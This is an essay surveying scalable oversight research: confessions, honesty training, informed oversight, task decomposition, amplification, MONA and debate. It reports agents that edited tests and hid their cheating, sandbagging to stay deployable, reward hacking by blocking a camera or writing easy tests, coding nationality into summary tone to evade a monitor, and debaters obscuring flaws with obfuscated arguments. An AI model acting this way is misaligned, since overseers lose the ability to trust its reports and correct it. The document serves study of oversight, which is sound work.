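An overseer who can't see how an agent produced its work can ask the agent. This helps only if the agent knows about its own faults, and there is good evidence that current agents usually do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on coding tasks, and in 97 per cent the agent's reasoning showed that it knew it was cheating. In about a third of the episodes, the agent knew but omitted the cheating from its report to the user or gave a misleading account. One agent found a faulty test that expected "hello world" to contain three words. It edited the test file, reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary", and never submitted a report.

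*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 43 per cent of the 681 runs that two AI judges both classed as cheating, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. These agents had information their overseers needed, so the difficulty was giving them a reason to disclose it.

### One reward for the work and the report

Christiano suggested adding a report to the game between the agent, A, and the overseer, B. A receives a request *x* and produces both its work *y* and a report *z*. For a story that may be plagiarised, Taylor and colleagues suggest that *z* could list the literary works it refers to or copies from. The agent's reward is then

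$$B(x,y,z) + \lambda\,\text{Info}(x,y,z)$$

where B is the overseer's rating of the work in light of the report, Info measures how informative the report is, and *λ* sets how much the overseer pays for information.

Suppose B gives a reward of 1 for an essay that seems to borrow nothing and deducts 0.1 for each borrowing disclosed in the report. Let Info be the number of borrowings disclosed. Each disclosure then changes the agent's reward by *λ* − 0.1.

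| What the agent does | Reward if *λ* = 0.05 | Reward if *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borrows 3 passages and discloses none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borrows 3 passages and discloses all | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Borrows 30 passages and discloses all | −0.50 | 4.00 |

If *λ* is below 0.1, the agent does better by hiding its sources. If *λ* is above 0.1, it does better by borrowing as much as possible and listing everything. At exactly 0.1, the agent has no reason to prefer disclosure to concealment, or original work to borrowed work.

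In practice no single value of *λ* would even be neutral, because some borrowings are worse than others. With *λ* = 0.1, an agent would hide a stolen argument that would lower its score by 0.5 and pad its report with borrowed phrases that would each lower it by 0.01. The overseer could remove the incentive to borrow more by rewarding the *share* of borrowings disclosed instead of the number. But to calculate the share, it would have to know how many borrowings there were, and then it would not need the report.

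### Separate rewards for the work and the report

The obvious fix is to train *y* only on quality and *z* only on informativeness. The agent then gains nothing by leaving a source out of the report, or by borrowing more to have more to disclose. Christiano considered this variant but had doubts about it.

One difficulty is whether B should read the report before rating the work. If it does, the agent loses reward for copying only when the report exposes it, so training would favour work whose faults are hard to explain. If B doesn't read the report first, a copied essay keeps its full reward, and the overseer may end up with an agent that admits to plagiarism but continues to plagiarise.

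It is also hard to measure how informative a report is. An overseer could measure how much the report changes its opinion, but a false report may change it just as much as a true one. If the report names a book, the overseer can check the book, but a statement about why the agent chose one supplier over another is much harder to confirm.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a *confession*, a second output that developers can request after the main answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. The confession has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

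A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. If the model being trained cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. It wrote in its confession that the letter did not meet the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

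Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of answers. This is encouraging, but the figure includes answers in which the model had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in 20 per cent of answers, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those cases. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

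### Why the truth might be easier to tell

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession, even though the confession's judge can be fooled. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of getting past them. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Even if denying the cheat in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should accept it that often, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

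The researchers tested this by training a model on the word-counting task with a judge that was bad at counting. The same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, and the judge became worse at recognising bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

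This is good evidence that a judge can reward honest confessions even when it can't reliably score the work. But the fault was simple, and even a judge that is bad at counting can confirm it once the model points it out. The argument is weaker when a lie is hard to detect and the truth is hard to explain. Suppose the judge detects a false denial 1 per cent of the time, but misunderstands an honest confession 5 per cent of the time and marks it as inaccurate. The denial then earns the reward 99 per cent of the time and the confession only 95 per cent. A plan that tampers with the SmartVault's cameras through an obscure physical effect might well be such a case. The model could also admit to a few small faults that the judge easily understands and leave out the serious one.

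### What confession training changed

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already made few false confessions. After bad behaviour, the trained model was much more likely to report plainly that the behaviour had broken an objective, whereas before training it had more often reported being unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

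So training made the confessions more useful, but it may not have made the model more honest. A model that stops saying "I'm not sure" may be checking its work more thoroughly. The tests pressured the model to misbehave in its main answer, but not specifically to lie about it afterwards. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure how far training corrects it.

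Training made the model less likely to confess fully in one test, which was of *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). In this test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most cases where it did not confess fully, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer reading such a confession would not learn the reason for the wrong answers, which is more worrying than the answers themselves.

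Confessions have some practical advantages. The judge doesn't need to know the correct verdict in advance, so developers can add confessions to all ordinary training tasks. The same model writes the answer and the confession, so it may be able to use internal information that a separate monitor would lack. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without written reasoning.

But the training is meant to reveal bad behaviour, not to stop it. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

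### Teaching a model to admit mistakes by example

Another approach uses imitation instead of rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Half of the first answers were false. They then gave the models hidden objectives and questioned them.

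*Spilling the Beans* reports that models trained on only 770 examples about factual mistakes also admitted to their hidden objectives when questioned. Interrogations of the trained models achieved an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for untrained models. This score combines the share of guilty agents that an interrogation identifies with the share of its accusations that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Questioning also recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the objectives, compared with none before training. The paper also found that the training could still produce honest admissions when the agent had orders to keep its objective secret and a false objective to offer as a decoy.

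The method has a serious side effect. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (2026), Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 this way and gave it new factual questions that the original model could answer. The trained model got 48 per cent wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the original. The training had taught the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. The researchers concluded that developers could use the method to audit a model but not to train one for release.

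They tried to fix this by training the model on its own mistakes instead of false answers supplied by someone else. Its error rate fell to 11 per cent, but its honesty no longer carried over well to other situations. In one test, the researchers gave the model an answer, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on supplied answers disowned wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than correct ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model.

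Nobody knows why. Perhaps the model believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them teaches it nothing about honesty. But the results were nearly identical for mistakes it made often and those it made only occasionally. The experiments used one model and mostly one training run for each version, so the explanation may differ in other settings. The results are still a reason for caution about confessions, because OpenAI's method also trains a model to report on its own answers. OpenAI used rewards and a stronger model, which may avoid the problem.

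Researchers usually test such methods on models they have told to hide something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead used models that already censor some topics. Training that encouraged disclosure made one of Alibaba's Qwen models somewhat better at recognising its own untruthful answers, but did not help a larger one.

### Letting the overseer learn from explanations

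If a confession never affects the reward for the work, the incentive to cheat remains. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders, 2017) proposes a way to remove that incentive later. The overseer, B, rates each piece of work before reading its explanation, but remembers all the earlier explanations. B then rewards the explanation only if it contains something B couldn't have worked out from what it already knew.

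Suppose an agent finds that it can translate an essay from an obscure Portuguese journal and pass it off as original:

| | Rating of the work | Payment for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time, with an explanation | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second time, with the same explanation | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| An original essay, with nothing new to explain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first time the agent submits a plagiarised essay and admits it, it receives a reward for both the essay and the admission. The overseer then knows to check foreign journals, so the trick stops working. Software companies similarly pay people who report security flaws. The agent loses nothing by explaining what it did, and each good explanation makes the overseer harder to fool.

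The scheme depends on explanations that apply to more than one case. If the agent says only "I copied this from page 40 of this book", B can detect copying from that book next time but not from any other. In a library of a million books, the agent could collect both rewards a million times. An explanation like "I translate essays from journals that your search doesn't cover" is much more useful, because B can change how it searches. Saunders acknowledges that the scheme doesn't help with deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way.

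It also assumes that the agent cares only about the current task. An agent that also cared about future tasks could keep the trick secret and earn 1 each time, or 100 over a hundred essays, instead of revealing it for an extra 0.5. Saunders treats every task as a separate episode so that training never rewards this kind of patience.

Training would also be harder, because the agent gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. There may also be a period when the agent can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well enough for B to understand, so it would deceive its overseer undetected. Saunders hoped that the agent would behave well in the long run if every deception eventually became explainable, but a single undetected deception could do irreversible damage before then.

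### Large penalties for faults that are rarely detected

Saunders also proposes a penalty that grows as detection becomes less likely. If copying an essay gains 1 when it goes undetected, and B catches it once in 1,000 times, the penalty must be more than 999 to deter copying. B must also be able to describe a set of possible evidence that always includes something that exposes the fault, such as every small group of books in a library.

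An agent trained by trial and error may never receive such a penalty. A critic in the discussion of Saunders's proposal noted that the number of examples an agent needs to estimate its average reward to within *ε* is roughly the variance of the reward divided by *ε*². With a penalty of 1,000, the average reward for copying is −0.001 and the variance is about 1,000. To tell that the average is negative, the agent would need to estimate it to within 0.001, which would take about a billion examples.

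A penalty of 2,000 makes this much easier. The average falls to about −1 and the variance rises to about 4,000, so about 4,000 examples would be enough for an accuracy of 1. But if B caught only one copy in a billion, the same calculation would give about 4 billion examples, even with a penalty twice the minimum needed to offset the agent's gain.

Saunders replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the average without receiving the penalty. Developers could let it ask in advance how B would judge a particular essay if shown a particular book, or they could show it examples of plagiarism with their penalties. The critic answered that the agent might learn from the examples only that those methods are punished, and would remain unsure about new ones. This is a strong objection because the scheme is meant to deter faults that the developers have not thought of.

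Another commenter pointed out an odd incentive in a version that raises the penalty as detection becomes less likely. An honest agent may worry that its essay accidentally resembles some obscure book, for which the penalty would be enormous. It might prefer to copy a famous book, where detection is almost certain and the penalty is small. One reply was that the agent would still do better by handing in nothing, and that obvious plagiarism is a much less dangerous failure than hidden plagiarism. Developers could also reduce the agent's worry by choosing some clearly acceptable essays and penalising the agent only when the evidence against its work is stronger than the typical evidence against those essays.

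### Penalising only what the agent leaves out

Saunders also suggested a less strict rule, under which the agent may report a fault and B applies the large penalty only if it finds another explanation that makes the work look worse than the report did.

This removes the dilemma over *λ*, at least in theory. Suppose an essay with a disclosed borrowing earns a reward of 0.9, and one with a hidden borrowing earns 1 unless B catches it, which happens once in 1,000 times. Hiding the borrowing has a lower expected reward than disclosing it if the penalty is more than 99, since 0.999 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.9. B doesn't reward disclosure itself, so the agent has no reason to borrow passages just to disclose them. The penalty is about a tenth of the 999 needed before, because the agent now has an honest option that earns only 0.1 less than an undetected borrowing.

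The agent still has to believe in a penalty that it rarely or never receives. B also has to distinguish concealment from ignorance, since an agent can't report a resemblance it doesn't know about. One possible solution in Saunders's discussion is for B to impose the penalty only if it finds both the matching book in the library and a place in the agent's memory that shows the copying. But one commenter noted that an overseer with a reliable record of the books the agent consulted could simply read those books.

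### What a report should contain

A list of sources is a good report if plagiarism is the only possible fault. It doesn't help if the agent has hidden an encrypted message in a picture, because the overseer would need to know the message or how the agent chose the picture's lowest-order bits. Taylor and colleagues asked what happens if the agent can also commit a third offence that nobody has considered, but could not say what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

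OpenAI's confessions are more flexible than a list of sources, because the model itself works out which objectives its answer should have met. A model asked for a picture of a cat could include "contains no hidden message" among them. But if the model leaves out an objective, the judge may not notice. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the form's questions honestly without mentioning a problem the form doesn't cover. They think a model's written reasoning may reveal such problems better, though its reliability is a separate question.

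Saunders's less strict rule treats a report as complete if no further explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the work. It doesn't require a list of possible faults, so it covers plagiarism, hidden messages and offences that nobody has named. However, only an overseer who could consider every possible explanation could apply it fully. Saunders warns that these explanations may include strange texts that would convince the overseer that good work was forbidden. A complete report might therefore have to answer false accusations as well as admit true ones.

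The agent could instead hand over everything in its memory, but that might be as hard to understand as the recording of every bit on the computer network. To make a useful report, the agent has to select the facts that would change the overseer's mind.

Developers can test how well an agent reports faults that the report form doesn't mention by planting such a fault and checking whether the agent discloses it. For example, they could ask for a summary of some files, plant a password in one of them, and see whether an agent that used the password says so when the form asks only about sources. Passing many such tests would be good evidence that the agent reports more than the form requires. It would be weaker evidence about faults the developers had not thought of, or about an agent that can recognise when a fault is a test.

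## Splitting the task into steps that people can judge

An overseer can decide how an agent has to work. In *decomposition*, the overseer splits the task into small steps, has somebody judge each one, and keeps a record of them all. If every step uses only the results of earlier steps, the record shows where the finished work came from, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

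### A painting in four steps

Suppose an overseer wants an original painting. They have the agent choose reference pictures, make sketches, develop one sketch into a composition, and then paint it. A different reviewer judges each step.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can catch | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose references | Twelve pictures, and a log of every picture the agent opened | A reference that already fulfils the commission | Pictures the agent remembers from training |
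| Sketch | The references and five sketches | A sketch that copies a reference | A sketch that copies a remembered picture |
| Compose | The chosen sketch and the composition | A composition that doesn't develop from the sketch | Borrowed details that happen to suit the sketch |
| Finish | The composition and the painting | A painting that departs from the composition | A message hidden in colour differences too small to see |

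The second reviewer has an easier job than an overseer who sees only the finished painting, because the reviewer has to compare each sketch with only twelve pictures instead of a million.

This saving depends on the agent having no other source. If it memorised a composition in training, it can sketch that composition without opening anything. The reviewer finds no match among the twelve references, so the sketch looks original, and the later reviewers confirm that the painting develops faithfully from it. The painting is still a copy, even though the log is accurate and every reviewer has done the job properly. Smaller steps wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who watched the agent draw each line would still not see that the composition was memorised.

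The log also has to come from the software and not from the agent, since assistants sometimes report steps they did not take.

### Copies of the agent as assistants

Decomposition can also help an overseer with questions that are too big for one person. In *factored cognition*, people or models each answer a small part of a question, and somebody combines their answers. In *factored evaluation*, people or models each judge a small part of the case for an existing answer. For example, a city that wants a new transit system could use factored cognition by having one helper estimate the building costs and another the number of passengers. If a consultant has already recommended a design, the city could use factored evaluation by having each helper check one claim in the recommendation.

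Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used factored cognition to train an agent on problems that its human teacher can't solve alone. Their method, *iterated amplification*, involves a person H and an agent X:

1. H receives a question and puts a subquestion to X. After a fixed number of subquestions, H uses X's replies to answer the original question.
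2. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. This model and copies of X answer many more questions together, so that H doesn't have to take part in each one.
4. X trains to give the team's answers directly, without the subquestions.

The four processes run in parallel. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only the answers that H can find unaided. Once X can give those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. As this repeats, X improves, but H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone.

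In one of the paper's five test tasks, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the task is to find where a number ends up after many applications of the rule. To find where 5 goes after 13 applications, H asks X where 5 goes after six. If X replies 40, H asks where 40 goes after six. If X then replies 9, H looks up where the rule sends 9 for the thirteenth application. H can manage two or three applications without help. Once X has learned those, the team can manage up to seven, and as X learns each new range, the limit rises to 15, then 31, then 63.

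X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short computer program took the place of H, and there was already a known way to split each task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems.

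### Why amplification needs informed oversight

The team's answers have a clear origin because the transcript contains every subquestion and reply. But X is trained only on questions and final answers, so the origin of its own answers is unclear. Christiano and colleagues say that X may end up solving the task in a totally different way, which they consider an advantage because working through the pieces is often slow.

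For the 64 numbers, this does no harm, because a right answer is right however X found it. But suppose a team produces original paintings in four steps, and X is trained to produce such paintings in one step. X may learn to compose, or it may learn to rework pictures it has memorized. The next team uses copies of this X as assistants, so even a complete transcript of that team's work contains replies whose origin nobody knows.

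The problem gets worse if X learns from rewards, which Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to require. The team is then the overseer, and X may have learned things that no team member knows. Christiano has therefore said that amplification needs a solution to informed oversight to be a good training scheme. But informed oversight needs an overseer that knows whatever the agent knows, and amplification was his main proposal for building one. This mutual dependence works only if each team knows enough to judge the next agent before that agent joins a team.

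Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a version in which the team regularly inspects X for deception. The team is always at least as strong as the system X is learning to imitate, but X may become stronger than that system by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger adds that even a weaker X might be able to hide its deception, because deception may be easier to hide than to find.

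### Film reviews in pieces

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested factored evaluation with human participants. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations, even when the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

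The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges had | Accuracy over all claims | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
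| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

With subclaims, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. This is a good result if the overseer mainly wants to avoid approving falsehoods. But the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim, with nothing to check it against, still reached 55 per cent this way. With other pass marks, accuracy with subclaims fell to 59 or 55 per cent. The last two rows differ by only about two film reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that an extra layer of subclaims helps.

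The mistakes are more informative. In one, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations in which Ebert called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats" seemed to support it. Ebert meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across his review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. In another, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film had spread despite a ban in China, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements had spread, but the reviewer had welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert couldn't have pointed it out with a quotation, because the problem was something missing from the review.

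Factored cognition also proved difficult for people. In a 2018 relay involving some of the same researchers, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each had only the notes and code left by earlier players. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. On one problem, a faulty line of code survived until the last of 41 players. A typical problem would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes, so a newcomer could easily spend a whole turn just understanding it. The players were inexperienced, and 15 of the problems got at most five turns, so a practised team might do much better.

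### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, without having to read the book. Having people read whole books would have cost over fifty times as much for each judgement.

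The tree of summaries also partly records where the final summary came from. A reader who sees in the final summary that a character dies at sea can trace that claim through the lower summaries to its source passage. Wu and colleagues say this works best for isolated facts. A judgement about a novel's theme is harder to trace because it may depend on hundreds of passages.

About 5 per cent of the books received a summary as good as a human one. The other summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. One model, trained only to imitate people's summaries, wrote "He introduces Laura" in its summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. It added that she had aggressive breast cancer, but didn't explain who she was or why she mattered to the book. A detail like this may belong in a summary of one passage but not in a summary of the whole book.

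The design can also miss errors. A person judging a higher summary compares it with the summaries below, so if one of those contains an invented event, a higher summary that repeats it looks faithful. The person has to trust that someone caught the error at a lower level.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, since current models summarise far better. The method is still a clear example of how people can supervise work they don't have time to read.

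### Marking the working

*Process supervision* rewards the steps an agent takes to reach a result, while *outcome supervision* rewards only the result. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 23 by writing 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 3 = 41, then adding the products to get 391. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right, so the model gets full marks under outcome supervision.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared rewarding results (outcome supervision) with rewarding steps (process supervision). Rewarding results was enough to get right answers and needed less work from human markers. Rewarding the steps, or using something that approximated such marking, helped to get correct steps as well. The paper recommends outcome supervision where a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and process supervision elsewhere. By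 that rule, an overseer should mark the steps of a painting or a business plan, since neither has such a test. Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied step-by-step marking further in 2023.

Marking each step doesn't stop an agent from using one step to get more reward at a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. If *r*₁ is the reward for the first step, training pushes that step to increase

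$$r_1 + E[r_2 + r_3 + \dots]$$

so the agent can gain by accepting a slightly lower mark now in order to mislead the reviewer later.

### Rewarding each step for what it promises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove the later rewards from this sum. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Each step earns its own immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be for the rest of the task:

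$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

The agent can still learn long plans, because *r*ᴬ rewards steps that prepare for later ones. But it learns only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance. A step that secretly sets up cheating earns nothing extra when the cheating succeeds.

In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, then a second reward if its program passed them. An agent asked for a program that recognises prime numbers could write ten correct tests that all use primes, followed by a program that always answers "yes". Suppose the overseer also gives a small bonus for tests that cover more cases:

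| The agent's tests | Reward for correct tests | Bonus for coverage | Reward for the program | Total in ordinary training | What the tests earn under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | **1.1** |
| All easy | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2.0** | 1.0 |

In ordinary training, the bonus would have to exceed 0.4 to make varied tests worthwhile. Under MONA, any bonus is enough. The real experiment had no bonus for coverage, so MONA only removed the reason to write easy tests. That was still enough to make a difference. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. (The researchers had first instructed the model to program badly, so that there would be something for training to improve.)

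They also tried a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that a neural network given ordinary training on this task cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes. With MONA, it never cheated, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. The test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a strategy that already behaved correctly.

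MONA stops working if the approval depends on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of a model finish the task and using its score as the approval. The agent learned to pass hidden hints to the fixed model, and the cheating returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan seems good, without waiting to see whether it appears to work. This avoids the difficulty Christiano described with the network agent, which may appear to succeed because it has disabled alarms.

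The method also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming agent could still write a program that recognises the ten test questions and returns the stored answers. An agent could also make a single step look more promising than it is, as with the memorised composition, where the sketch alone misleads the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately, and using other methods to catch faults within a step.

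### The cost in performance

MONA can stop an AI from learning harmful plans that its overseer doesn't understand, but it can also stop the AI from learning excellent ones. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's thirty-seventh move at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging each move in advance would probably have given it a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

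In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. For a task such as running a company, the outcome measure may be faulty, and a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the fault. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems and would improve monitoring there first.

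A better overseer reduces the loss. Approval doesn't have to be quick, so developers could use prediction markets or entire research projects to judge a single type of step. An overseer may also recognise a good step that they would never have thought of, so the agent can still become better than its overseer at the task. But judging steps this carefully is expensive, and a rival who rewards results doesn't have to pay for it.

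Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with approval from a trained model, as a real developer would have to. The best version never cheated, but it did what the researchers wanted in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, which seems right, since this agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original one for about a million. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either. Heath's approval model had also learned to recognise cheating, and MONA's designers wanted a method that didn't require this.

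### Skill that does not split

Some good work may not consist of steps that people can judge separately. Hubinger describes the ideal result of amplification as a massive tree of people consulting one another, and points out that such a tree may be unable to reproduce a flash of insight. Ought found a modest example in the film reviews of Ebert, who sometimes conveyed that a film was good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence. Claims based on such paragraphs were hard to support with quotations, and Ought's method rejected several true ones.

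Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting needn't be efficient. If ten copies of an agent working together do only 10 per cent better than one copy, the agent still has something better to learn from. If every round of training kept a gain of 10 per cent, 25 rounds would improve the agent more than tenfold. They also note that organisations often outperform individuals despite employees' conflicting interests, which copies of an agent needn't have.

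This is a good reply for tasks where splitting helps a little. But the gains add up only if the task can still be split at each new level of skill, which the toy experiments couldn't test. The reply also doesn't cover knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. After thirty years of practice, a doctor may recognise a rare disease at a glance but be unable to give a chain of reasons that a layperson could check. An overseer who requires such reasons would have to reject the diagnosis.

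### Sound steps that make a bad whole

If an argument has ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. Ten reviewers who each see one step may all reasonably approve it, even though the argument as a whole is unreliable. Somebody also has to judge the combination, which is itself a step and may be the hardest one.

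An agent can also learn to produce steps that each look harmless but work together. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent had to assess loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote the application to leave out nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time.

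With ordinary training, the agent hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh applicant and an English one both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent described the finances of the Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, in positive terms, but wrote that the English applicant's extremely low margin needed careful consideration. Each summary might pass as an ordinary assessment, and the later decision seemed to follow from it. A reviewer with a single summary could not have detected the code. The researchers did so by changing only the nationality on applications, which made the agent's decisions much worse.

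The MONA agent did not use nationality and did about as well as possible without it. This is strong evidence that removing the later reward removes the reason to coordinate steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring teaches agents to hide things. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

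MONA also can't guarantee that an agent won't coordinate its steps for some other reason, such as a goal it acquired before this training. It only ensures that the training doesn't reward such coordination.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *debate*, a form of factored evaluation, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. To defend a large computer program, the first debater might break its case into claims about individual functions. The second chooses a claim to dispute, the first breaks that claim down further, and they continue until they disagree about something a person can check without reading the whole program, such as which version of a software library the company uses.

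This works if the attacker can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can prevent that. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal the factors, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he has one chance in ten of being right. Alice then divides that range into ten, and after six rounds his chance of having picked the right range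 every time is one in a million.

This is an *obfuscated argument*. Bob could show the judge his test instead, but Alice can reply that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake and that she can't find it either. The two positions look much the same to the judge.

The trick doesn't require special mathematics. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice can pick any statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. If she defends each assertion in the same way for ten rounds, she has 1,024 small claims with a single error among them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in Beth Barnes's earlier experiments, in which people debated physics problems.

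Amplification has the same weakness. A team may split a question into subquestions that its assistants can't really answer, and nobody will notice unless somebody checks the whole tree of subquestions.

### Estimating the odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which Bob no longer has to locate the error. Alice, the *prover*, splits the problem into claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns *t* − *p* for saying "too low" and *p* − *t* for saying "too high", where *p* is Bob's probability for that claim and *t* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. Bob loses whatever she earns.

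For the ten ranges, Bob says that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she can do no better than pick a range at random. Saying "too low" then earns her on average

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = 0$$

and saying "too high" also earns nothing. If she does know where the factor is, she can say "too high" for that range and earn 0.9, but this exposes the flaw in her own argument. She also gets next to nothing for her original claim, because the protocol rewards it according to Bob's initial estimate, and Bob has already run the quick test.

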